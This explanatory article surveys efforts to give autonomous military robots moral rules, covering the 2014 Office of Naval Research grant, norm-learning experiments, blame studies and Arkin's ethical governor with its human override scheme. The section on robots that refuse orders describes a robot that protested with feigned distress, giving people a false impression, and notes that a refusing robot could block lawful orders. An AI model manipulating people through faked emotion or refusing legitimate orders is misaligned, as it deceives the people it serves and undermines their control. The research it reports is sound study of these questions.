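# Giving autonomous military systems moral rules: whose values, and which rules of engagement in which theatre

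## Autonomous military systems, and what it would mean to give them moral rules

An autonomous military system is a military machine, with or without weapons, that chooses some of its own actions after someone switches it on. Since the 2000s researchers, funded largely by the US military, have studied whether engineers can give such machines moral rules, meaning instructions that keep the machine from doing what people consider wrong. The best-known effort is by a university team that received a $7.5 million award from the US Office of Naval Research in 2014, but the basic ideas are older.

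Two imagined machines show why people thought the rules necessary. The first is a small tracked robot that an army engineer unit sends into a collapsed apartment block after an earthquake. Its designers gave it the task of finding living people and reporting where they are, and programmed responses to the events they expected, such as a steep slope, a lost radio link or a low battery. Forty minutes in, its microphones pick up two voices. The only way to the nearer person is over a loose slab, and the other person may be lying under it. The program doesn't cover this situation, but the robot will still do something, even if it only stops, and stopping would delay help for the people in the rubble.

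The other machine is an armed robot at a checkpoint outside a town in a war zone. Its designers planned for cars that stop and cars that attack. A car approaches, slows down, then speeds up, while the driver waves an arm out of the window. He may be a bomber, his brakes may have failed, or his wife may be in labour on the back seat. The robot could fire, sound a siren, lower a barrier, back away, or pass the decision to a soldier, who would have about three seconds to make it.

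Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) distinguish operational from functional morality in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the Office of Naval Research. A robot is operationally moral when its designers can foresee every option it will meet and program the right response to each, so that they do all the moral thinking in advance. A robot is functionally moral when it can assess and respond to moral considerations itself. Lin, Bekey and Abney argue that operational morality becomes inadequate as machines gain more freedom of action, meet conditions or uses their designers did not have in mind, and run software that is too complex for engineers to predict what it will do with new inputs.

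### Weapons, and everything else

The term "autonomous weapon system" is narrower, and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch broadly share. It covers a good deal of old equipment, including missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar, and even landmines. Governments can also define the term so tightly that nothing meets it. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, and said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

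On the standard view, the checkpoint robot is an autonomous weapon system if it can select a target and fire without human approval. If a soldier must choose each target, it is an armed autonomous military system but not an autonomous weapon system.

Most of the public argument is about weapons, yet most of the moral choices that a military robot faces need not involve firing. Lin and colleagues cite news reports that the United States had sent over 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan and that these had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Where American ground robots did carry weapons, a soldier fired them from a safe distance, so the robots did not decide when to kill. A machine that searches, drives, carries the wounded or watches a crowd still has to choose whom to reach first, whether to break down a door, or whether to film people. The checkpoint robot, too, would spend nearly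 all its time on questions such as how long to keep a family waiting in the sun and whether to let an ambulance jump the queue.

### The rules soldiers already have

Soldiers follow existing rules rather than working out right and wrong from scratch, and most proposals for machines borrow those rules. In war, they come first from international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which includes the Geneva Conventions. Three of its duties matter most here.

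Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. The gunman at an enemy roadblock is a lawful target, but the man selling melons next to him is not.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a full block of flats to kill one sniper would almost certainly break this rule. Lin and colleagues use the word more loosely to mean using no more force than the goal requires, which could allow artillery to clear a hillside but not a nuclear weapon. The legal rule is harder to program because even the smallest bomb that will do the job can kill too many bystanders for what the attacker gains. A computer would need some way of weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

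Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. A commander who could hit an arms depot at noon or at midnight, with the same military result, should choose midnight if the civilian workers have gone home by then.

Rules of engagement are orders from a military authority on when, where, how and against whom force may be used. They can be much stricter than the law of war. A general who wants to calm a town may forbid troops to fire on any car whose occupants have not fired first, even where the law would allow it.

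Outside armed conflict, soldiers must follow the law-enforcement standard, a rule of human-rights law that allows lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. For example, a soldier patrolling a flooded city in their own country may not shoot a looter running away with a television.

### Three ways to program morality

Lin and colleagues sort the possible designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. They credit much of this part to the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

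In a top-down design, engineers take a moral theory or a code of rules, work out what information and calculations a computer would need to apply it, and write the algorithm. The code may be a set of prohibitions or a single instruction to add up the good and bad results of each option and choose the best. This approach has the advantage of defining the moral standard in advance, in terms broad enough to cover a great many situations, but the standard is hard to apply. Rule-writers tend to produce rules that are either so vague that people can argue about what they require or so rigid that they give wrong results in new surroundings. Lin and colleagues give the example of a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen fighter. A robot with orders to protect people from harm would need a good deal of information about medicine, context and human psychology to determine that it should leave the surgeon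 alone.

Bottom-up design starts with learning. Designers place the machine in many situations, real or simulated, reward the conduct they approve of, and let a pattern of behaviour build up, roughly as a child's does. In the evolutionary version, they test a population of programs, keep and recombine the best performers, and test again. This makes the machine flexible, because it can vary its response as conditions change. But someone still has to decide what to reward. Lin and colleagues remark that "survival of the most moral" is no help until someone defines "most moral" in a form that a computer can score. If its trainers rewarded the rubble robot for each survivor it rescued, it might well learn to pass over the people who take longest to reach. The 2008 report also described the learning techniques of its day as rudimentary. They have since improved, but people still have to decide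 what the machine should learn.

Hybrid systems combine fixed rules with learned behaviour. Lin and colleagues preferred this approach and modelled it on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on an agent's character more than on single acts. Training would give the robot good habits for its particular job, and the rules would serve as a check on what it had learned. A hybrid could in principle handle cases the rule-writers missed without giving up the written standard entirely. However, engineers would have to make both parts work, separately and together, including when two virtues conflict. Lin and colleagues admitted that a virtuous robot was many technical steps away.

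For the near term, they proposed the more modest step of programming the machine with the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement in place of a full morality, and using it only where those rules are enough. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was already taking a similar approach with what he called an ethical governor, a software component that blocks a lethal action unless it satisfies a set of encoded rules.

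### Better than soldiers?

The original argument for this work came from Arkin, who claimed that a machine might break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. He did not claim that it could be morally perfect. Lin and colleagues adopted his standard, which they thought looked low but was very important to meet.

The reasoning starts from the fact that some soldiers commit war crimes because they are afraid, exhausted or furious, or because they want revenge for a dead friend. A robot has none of these states and need not put its own survival first, so it can let a car come closer, or go up to a doorway to see who is inside, where a frightened soldier would shoot. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers owe civilians this kind of care even at some risk to themselves, and Arkin thought a machine with no life to lose could meet that demand more easily. Lin and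 colleagues add that a robot that records what it sees might discourage abuse by the soldiers around it.

For the human side of the comparison, Arkin and Lin's team both used the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), a study of US troops in Iraq. The advisory team worked from 28 August to 3 October 2006 at the request of the commanding general in Iraq, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Earlier surveys in the series did not cover battlefield ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

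The answers were bad enough. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines said that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, the Sun Journal reported. The survey's own summary, which Lin and colleagues quote, adds that well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade's life, and that nearly a third had met ethical situations in Iraq in which they did not know how to respond. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, set out the soldiers' answers, without the Marines', next to those from the following year's survey:

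| Soldiers who said that they… | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| had unit members who ignored the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 6% | 5% |
| would report a unit member for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
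| would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

Lin and colleagues quote a summary with the much-repeated figure of about 10 per cent of troops "mistreating" a non-combatant. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* makes clear that this figure includes damage to property, so it does not mean that one in ten had hurt somebody. The share of soldiers who admitted hitting or kicking anyone was 6 per cent. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* made the findings sound milder, saying that the troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them, but this is hard to reconcile with what the troops themselves reported.

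This evidence supports Arkin's argument to the extent that it shows plenty of room for improvement in how human soldiers behave. It is also consistent with the idea that the strain of fighting wears down restraint. Warner and colleagues found that the frequency and intensity of combat predicted misconduct better than anything else they measured, and that post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted it once they controlled for combat. But these are anonymous self-reports, much of the conduct in them falls well short of a war crime, and soldiers' conduct can improve. After the 2007 survey, a US commander in Iraq ordered ethics training for his whole division, a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which unit leaders discussed clips from war films with their own troops. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade before the training with 421 afterwards. Reports of needless damage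 to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. There was no untrained control group, and although the second survey came about three months after the training, soldiers who had been told what counts as misconduct may have been less willing to admit to it. Even so, a fair test would compare the machine with well-trained soldiers rather than with the soldiers of 2006.

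The survey also has no evidence about how machines behave. A machine that feels no anger won't commit crimes out of anger, but it can still make errors and malfunction. Lin and colleagues themselves report that in October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned and killed nine of that army's own soldiers. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports a 2014 talk to US Army researchers in which Arkin said that giving machines human moral reasoning any time soon was "not possible". He recommended using them for narrow jobs such as room clearing and perimeter protection, where designers can say what the right action is.

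### Whose values, and in which place

Even if engineers could build a machine that reliably followed whatever rules they gave it, somebody would still have to choose the values behind those rules. Lin and colleagues concede that there is no single answer to whose morality to implement, but set the question aside on the grounds that American robots would follow the US military's own code. That may satisfy the US military, but it is less obvious that it should satisfy the driver at the checkpoint, an allied government with soldiers on the same road, or the American public.

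Agreeing on values does not settle how the rules should change from place to place. Lin and colleagues note that rules of engagement may differ from one mission to the next, and they differ even more between theatres, the military word for the place and kind of operation in which a force works. An army that brought the checkpoint robot home to guard a flooded city would have to change the robot's instructions, even if the army's values stayed the same. In the war zone, the robot may have had permission to fire on an enemy fighter who posed no immediate threat. Shooting a person who posed no immediate threat at home, under the law-enforcement standard, would be an unlawful killing.

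## The 2014 Office of Naval Research grant and what the teams built

In May 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps, announced a five-year, $7.5 million grant for work on robots that can tell right from wrong. The money came from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a Department of Defense scheme for problems that need several academic fields. Paul Bello, who directed the office's cognitive science programme, was the programme officer. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was principal investigator. His co-investigators were Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Selmer Bringsjord, the head of cognitive science at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

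Published accounts disagree about who else was on the team. Tucker's *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* and Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* count Yale and Georgetown among the recipients of the money. The project's page at Scheutz's Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Lab at Tufts also lists five universities. The most detailed list is in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014), which names John Mikhail of Georgetown and Joshua Knobe of Yale as consultants. Tufts University's announcement, *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014), gives the same account. Three universities probably did the research, and a scholar at each of the other two advised them.

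### What the Navy wanted

Bello's slides, *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, give the clearest account of the Navy's motives. They date from when the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons was new. Bello wrote that there was no foreseeable plan to take humans out of decisions about lethal force, and that targeting should not be the focus of the discussion. He listed other military work of interest, namely disaster relief, first response, search and rescue, surveillance and medical robotics. He saw his job as making autonomy "less dumb" and helping machines deal more fluently with people.

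Bello also thought earlier research was too narrow. Other groups had put regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict into formal terms, but he called the results "point solutions" that showed nothing like general moral competence or common sense. Arkin's ethical governor fits that description. Bello wanted researchers to first study how people form moral concepts, judge an act and explain themselves, then use the findings to design the machine.

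He told Tucker that the systems he had in mind were much more useful for rescue and medicine, but that "we can't take the idea of in-theater robots completely off the table".

### Four capacities

Malle described the goal in an interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown University. He said people usually think of moral competence as doing the right thing, but he named four other capacities that a morally competent person has and said a robot would need at least some of them.

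Malle writes that the robot needs "knowledge of a system of norms appropriate for the community one resides in". That community is fairly clear in a nursing home, where residents, staff and families share a building and most of their expectations. It is less clear for a military robot, because an American robot at a checkpoint abroad works alongside its own unit, under the US military's code, and among townspeople who may think it shameful for a machine to film their daughters. Malle's wording doesn't specify which of these is the robot's community. The everyday scenes his team went on to study, such as libraries and jogging paths, did not require a choice between communities.

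Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, explained how norms could guide the software that plans a robot's actions. A prescription, such as "help the wounded", gives the robot a goal, and the stronger the prescription, the more urgent the goal. A permission leaves the current goal in place. A prohibition makes the robot drop a goal if pursuing it would involve a forbidden act or result. Checking every possible plan against every norm could take far too much computing, so they suggested that the robot compare a new goal with the short list of duties for its present context, and ask a human if the goal isn't on the list.

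A morally competent robot would also notice when people break norms and judge how serious the breach is. Malle's laboratory was turning its theory of blame into a form a computer could use. Blame depends on the harm done and on other factors, which in Bello's slides include what the person believed, wanted and intended, what they had a duty to do, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. Without that information, a robot could not distinguish a soldier who shoves a prisoner out of the line of fire from one who shoves him out of spite.

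The last capacity is a vocabulary for talking about violations, so that the robot can justify its actions or apologise. Malle's group collected moral terms from a thesaurus, lists of basic English and everyday conversation. A machine's apology may well be hollow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey told Tucker that a robot with ethical rules "won't really care". An explanation is still useful, because an officer who knows why the robot drove past a casualty can correct the rule.

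Malle told Stacey that the result would almost certainly be a network of processes for perception, norms, learning, decisions and communication, and that hoping to build a single moral module would be a grave mistake. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divided moral competence into a different set of components and included emotion in moral judgement.

### The robot medic and the Marine

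The team's example for the press was a robot medic ordered to take urgently needed medication to a field hospital. On the way, it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone and must decide whether to stop. If it stops, it finds that the Marine may die of internal bleeding unless it applies traction, a steady pull on the leg that will hurt him badly. It must then decide whether it may cause that pain.

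A checklist would not help the robot much, because two good rules, "help a wounded soldier" and "deliver the medicine", can conflict, and the person who ordered the delivery had the authority to do so. Bringsjord proposed a quick check against simple rules, with slower reasoning in formal logic for cases the rules could not settle. Scheutz planned software that would let a robot override its own planned actions on moral grounds, so the delivery order alone would not determine what it did.

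The team later produced an algorithm for clashes of this kind, written by Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz and summarised by Malle and colleagues. It searches for the course of action with the lowest total penalty for broken norms. Stronger norms carry higher penalties, and the penalty grows for as long as the robot stays in breach. Suppose engineers give "deliver without delay" a weight of 3 and "help the wounded" a weight of 2. Traction takes 10 minutes, so stopping carries a penalty of 3 × 10 = 30. If the robot drives on, the Marine waits 40 minutes for another medic, and the penalty is 2 × 40 = 80. The robot therefore stops, although delivery is the stronger norm.

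These numbers are invented and the arithmetic simplifies the method, but the example shows how much the decision depends on the weights. If the engineers raise the weight of delivery from 3 to 9, the penalty for stopping rises to 90 and the robot drives on. The algorithm cannot determine which weight is right or how long the patients at the hospital can wait, which a human medic would try to find out by radio.

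The pain is an easier problem. Most people accept a rule against hurting others with an exception for life-saving treatment, so the robot could apply traction. The problem would be harder if the Marine were conscious and told the robot to stop.

### Norms that depend on the place

Someone has to identify norms before engineers can weigh them. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do the same. Queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a preference, because many people do it without demanding that others do.

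On this definition a community can have bad norms. Fewer than half of the soldiers in the 2006 survey in Iraq said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. A robot that learned its norms from those soldiers might well learn not to report such mistreatment. Coggins and Steinert (2023) raise the same kind of objection in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, arguing that such robots in general may adopt a community's biases and outdated customs along with its good manners.

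*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2017) proposed that people's norms are structured and that context activates the relevant ones. The later paper with Bello describes this structure as a network. Each point is an instruction, such as "be quiet", together with its strength. A link between two points represents the probability that both are active in the same context. Norms that most people share are probably at the core, with less common ones around the edge.

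There are two models of how context activates norms. In one, the robot uses features of its situation, such as the room, the hour, who is present and its own role, to identify the kind of place it is in. If it concludes that it is in a library, it applies the library's norms. In the other, each feature activates norms directly, without the robot identifying the place. A chair activates one norm and a person giving a speech activates another, and the robot ends up with the right set because such features usually occur together.

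Under the first model, a robot that mistook a field hospital for a command post would apply a whole set of wrong norms. Under the second, a rifle leaning against the hospital wall might trigger one wrong norm among many right ones, but a supervisor would have no single label, such as "hospital", to check.

### How the team collected and taught norms

Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, used money from the grant and from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to survey 100 online workers. Each worker saw four photographs from a set of eight everyday scenes and answered the same one of three questions about each: what a person is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. They had 60 seconds per picture to type their answers.

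Among the workers who listed permissions, 84 per cent named reading for the library, and 87 per cent named running for the jogging path. Of the 56 most common permissions, seven for each of the eight scenes, only five appeared in more than one scene. In a second experiment, 360 workers judged 14 actions per picture, half taken from the first group's answers for that scene and half from its answers for other scenes. For permissions, they accepted 97.2 per cent of the scene's own actions and 66.1 per cent of those from other scenes, though only 43 per cent of the latter in the library.

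Sarathy and colleagues stored each norm as a rule with two numbers between 0 and 1 in front of it. One of their examples for the library is:

[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ F action(X, yelling)

This means that if X is in the library, X is forbidden (F) to yell. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number is how far the evidence leaves room for it to be true. Both are close to 1 here, so the robot can be confident in the norm. In the example of a ban on talking, the numbers are 0.3 and 0.6 because the evidence is mixed.

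A norm with no evidence begins at [0, 1]. For each new answer, the program takes a weighted average of the old range and the range that the new answer would give by itself. If the old range has a weight of 0.9 and the new answer 0.1, a clear "yes" changes [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that changes it to [0.09, 0.9]. The range narrows as answers come in, and its middle moves towards the share of people who said yes.

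The researchers tested this on the answers of 30 people for each of two scenes, the library and the jogging path. Each scene had six actions, four of which were the same in both. The program's estimates moved close to the real shares, so it learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. The success is modest because the program received direct answers to a direct question and did not have to see or interpret anything.

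The method also weights each source of evidence by its reliability or expertise, which affects whose values a robot learns. Sarathy and colleagues gave all their participants the same weight. An army that used the method would have to decide whether a colonel's answer should count for more than a private's, and whether to count a villager's at all.

Learning by watching people is harder still. Malle and colleagues point out that people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing a robot could observe, and that people are rarely praised for following everyday norms such as standing in a queue. They concluded that designers should give a robot legal, moral and social norms in advance, then let it learn more from instruction, observation and correction. They knew that some people would deliberately teach it badly, and trusted the rest of the community to make up for this. That trust is reasonable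 in a nursing home, but in an occupied town many of the people around the robot could gain by misleading it.

They also wrote in 2019 that machines could not yet recognise the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what, in which role and where. That was before AI models could describe photographs in full sentences, and the claim is probably too strong now. A robot that can describe a scene correctly must still work out which norms apply there.

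### How people judge a robot's choices

Engineers who want a robot to follow its community's norms need to know whether the community wants the same conduct from a robot as from a person. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), which won a best-paper award at that year's human-robot interaction conference, according to the Tufts HRI Lab. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a human or robot repairman who could save a group of people by an act that would kill one other person as a side effect. Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable from the robot. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either.

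This result depended on the details of the story. When Scheutz and Malle changed it so that the repairman used the one person as the means of saving four others, people judged the sacrifice worse than inaction, whether the repairman was human or robot.

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz applied the question to war, using a dilemma adapted from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike would kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. The military and legal commanders have approved the strike. In the first study, 720 online participants read that a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had either launched the missile or cancelled the strike. They said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 100.

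Many participants rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision at all. The researchers excluded them, which removed 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. Among the rest, 26 per cent thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20 per cent thought cancelling was wrong and 28 per cent thought launching was wrong. Blame showed the same reversal between pilot and machines, though the effect was small.

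Malle and colleagues looked for the reason in two further studies, with 549 and 556 participants. People expected similar conduct from all three, with 83 per cent saying the pilot should launch, 83 per cent the AI and 80 per cent the drone. The researchers suggest that people excuse the pilot for launching and blame him for cancelling because he is part of a chain of command that has approved the strike. To test this, they told some participants that the commanders had left the decision entirely to the pilot. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, but the change was just short of statistical significance. When they removed the word "autonomous" from nearly all of the drone's story, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant.

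The 2015 experiments and the drone studies therefore conflict on whether people hold robots to different norms than humans. Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarize research on life-and-death decisions in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and favor the view that the norms are the same. They find that many people are willing to judge a machine morally, though a large number are not.

Over 80 per cent of respondents wanted the missile launched. This may be the most uncomfortable result for a military designer, because a robot that took its norms from these answers would fire with a child in the blast zone. Respondents in the first study received 35 cents for about three and a half minutes' work, and knew for certain that the men in the compound were terrorists. A commander in a real operation would rarely be that certain, and would have to apply the legal rules on proportionality and precautions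 whatever a survey found.

### Robots that refuse

A robot with norms will sometimes receive an order that breaks one. In *The Moral Beauty of a Disobedient Robot*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Scheutz says he expects that every robot that takes instructions will need to be able to say no. The article connects this work to the 2014 project.

He and his student Gordon Briggs designed a way to do it in *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (2015). Before the robot obeys, its software checks five things:

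- whether it knows how to do what the person asks
- whether it is physically able to
- whether it can do it now, given its other goals
- whether the person's role obliges it to obey
- whether the act would break a norm

If a check fails, the robot declines and gives the reason. In a demonstration, a small humanoid robot refused an order to walk off the edge of a table because there was nothing to support it. When the person giving the order promised to catch it, the robot walked forward.

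Briggs and Scheutz had also studied robots that protest. In a 2014 experiment, people told a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built, and the robot objected and acted distressed. Some of the people held back. The robot had no feelings, so its protest worked by giving them a false impression, which would be a doubtful method in a military unit even for a good cause.

Refusal has a military use because soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. A robot that would not fire on prisoners could prevent a crime that a frightened private might commit. But the same robot could misread the scene and refuse a lawful order, and the delay might harm its unit. In the tabletop demonstration, the robot also changed its answer because a person made a promise it could not verify. An enemy who had captured the robot could make promises too. The check on the speaker's role is meant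 to help with this, but it works only if the robot can tell who is speaking.

### What the project delivered

The original plan, as the Tufts HRI Lab describes it, included a hierarchy of reasoning systems, from a fast one that flags morally charged situations to slow, elaborate logics. Language software would let the robot take in information in English and justify its decisions to people. The researchers would build their work into DIARC, a robot software architecture that Scheutz's laboratory already used, and release much of the code as open source. The project was to end with demonstrations in which robots acted ethically despite changing conditions and competing values.

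The team mainly delivered a large number of papers, which the laboratory lists up to 2019. They include the norm experiments, algorithms for learning norms and resolving conflicts between them, the studies of blame, and the work on refusing orders. Each is useful but deals with a small piece of the problem. There is no public sign that any robot medic could deal with the injured Marine from start to finish, or that any military robot in service has used the project's software.

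In 2019, five years after the award, Scheutz, Malle and Bello wrote that there was still no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. *AI in the Sky* (2019), the published version of the drone studies, starts from the premise that morally competent artificial agents have not yet emerged in society.

After the grant, Malle, Rosen and colleagues continued working on the learning problem at Brown in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020). Malle and the philosopher Philip Robbins later edited a handbook of moral psychology that includes *Norms* (2025), a chapter on the role of norms in human morality. Olson, who was not part of the team, begins the thesis *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025) by claiming that artificial agents, including military robots, still "fundamentally lack social and moral competence". Olson uses this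 claim to justify the thesis and does not present it as a test result, but it is close to what Bello wrote about the field before the grant began.

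## Checking a planned action against written rules

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor uses rules that people write in advance, not norms it learns from the people around it. Ordinary control software proposes an action, and the governor compares that action with the rules before any command reaches the weapon. Arkin built it for the US Army Research Office in a three-year project that ended in 2009. He named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running at a safe speed.

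### The conditions for firing

In an interview with the Italian foundation Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said he would start by assuming that a robot may carry a weapon but may never use it on its own. He would then encode everything the laws of war forbid, and after that a few clearly recognisable situations in which the robot has to fire.

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe how the governor works. It receives the proposed action, the robot's perception of the target, any intelligence from the military network, and mission data such as the borders of the "kill zones" where a commander allows attacks. Software turns these inputs into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone or close to a hospital.

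Each rule is a short record containing its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, an English description, whether it is active on this mission, and a logical formula that the computer can evaluate. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The prototype kept the laws of war in long-term memory, which nobody could change without two people's permission, and the mission's own rules in short-term memory.

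The condition for firing, condensed from the team's algorithm, is:

fire only if A ∧ D ∧ (∀c ∈ C_forbid: ¬c) ∧ (∃c ∈ C_oblige: c) ∧ P

The governor blocks the shot unless five conditions are all met. People must have authorised lethal force for a military purpose and accepted responsibility for it (A). The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty (D). No active prohibition can apply, and at least one active obligation must. Finally, there must be some way to attack that keeps expected civilian harm within a set limit (P). If a prohibition is the reason for blocking the shot, the governor also reports which one to the robot's planning software and the human operator.

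Unusually, Arkin's robot may fire only when its orders require it to, so that every shot follows from an instruction that a person wrote. A soldier usually doesn't have to fire at an enemy fighter whom the law allows him to attack.

### The cemetery and the convoy

The team's main example comes from a September 2006 news story, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulated version, a drone flies a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers inside two kill zones. It finds such a group in a cemetery in one of the zones. The control software is designed to attack any enemy it has identified, so it proposes to fire.

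The governor now holds four relevant statements: the target is identified, it is a group of soldiers, it is in a kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. One of the stored prohibitions, which protects cultural property, has this logical form:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

Both halves are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack without checking whether the drone's orders require it to fire.

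This is the right result if the aim is to match what the US military did, but the rule is cruder than the law, which allows exceptions to the protection of cultural property for military necessity. The rule also does not cover funerals or mourners. If the same people had held the ceremony in an open field, this prohibition would not have applied, and the families' safety would have depended on the estimate of civilian harm.

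Another of the team's simulations shows how that estimate works. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a full apartment building on another and a parked taxi close by. The governor searches the possible combinations of available weapon and release point, discards any that break a prohibition, and looks for the one that does least harm. The simulation gives a 500-pound guided bomb a 90 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, a missile 20 per cent and a chain gun 2 per cent. The search ends with a release point from which the bomb spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

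A table determines whether that is acceptable. Someone rates the military necessity of the target from 1 to 5. The table allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. These values are hypothetical, but even with better ones, the person who rates the target would make most of the judgement that the law calls proportionality, and the software would look up the answer. At level 5 in this version, only the prohibitions can stop an attack.

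### Signatures, overrides and guilt

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly take the blame for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, replied with a "responsibility advisor", software that makes people accept responsibility before the mission starts. The operator enters their name, military ID number and date of last training, then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen shows the obligations to use force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must tick a box for each obligation. The software then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

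Arkin and his co-authors also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. They point out that badly worded or explained rules of engagement have already contributed to unnecessary deaths among human soldiers. They rule out neural networks and similar learning methods for the ethical parts of the system, because an operator cannot accept responsibility for rules that nobody can read.

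An operator can also override the governor. One person at the operator's console can immediately stop the robot from firing, without first reading an explanation. To make the robot fire after the governor has blocked a shot, the operator must first read and tick off every rule the shot would break, and two people must then send separate coded authorisations. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend this second kind of override and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

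The third component, the ethical adaptor, responds to harm that has already happened. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its forecast. If the damage is worse than expected, a number called "guilt" goes up, though the team says the robot feels nothing. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off another class of weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it switches off all of them, but the robot can still do reconnaissance. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

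In the worked example, a drone bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no harm to civilians. Two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. The calculation is:

guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100. The 2 is the number of dead civilians, each with a weight of 1. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for underestimating the deaths and the damage to buildings, respectively, by one step each. The factor of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission and would be lower for a more important one.

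Arkin and colleagues chose these weights arbitrarily and warn against using them in practice. The example still shows that such a formula can contain choices an army might defend but could fail to notice. Two expected civilian deaths would have added only 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points if the rules had allowed them. A single death on the robot's own side has infinite weight, which would disarm the robot at once.

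All of this took place in MissionLab, the laboratory's simulator. Arkin (2009) lists the governor, the advisor and the adaptor as finished prototypes in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, and documents the results with videos of simulated missions. To test the advisor, an experimenter pretended to be a new user. One of the two test missions recreated a video in which a helicopter crew receives an order to kill a wounded man, and the advisor correctly displayed the rules on prisoners. Further experiments were planned to test whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely.

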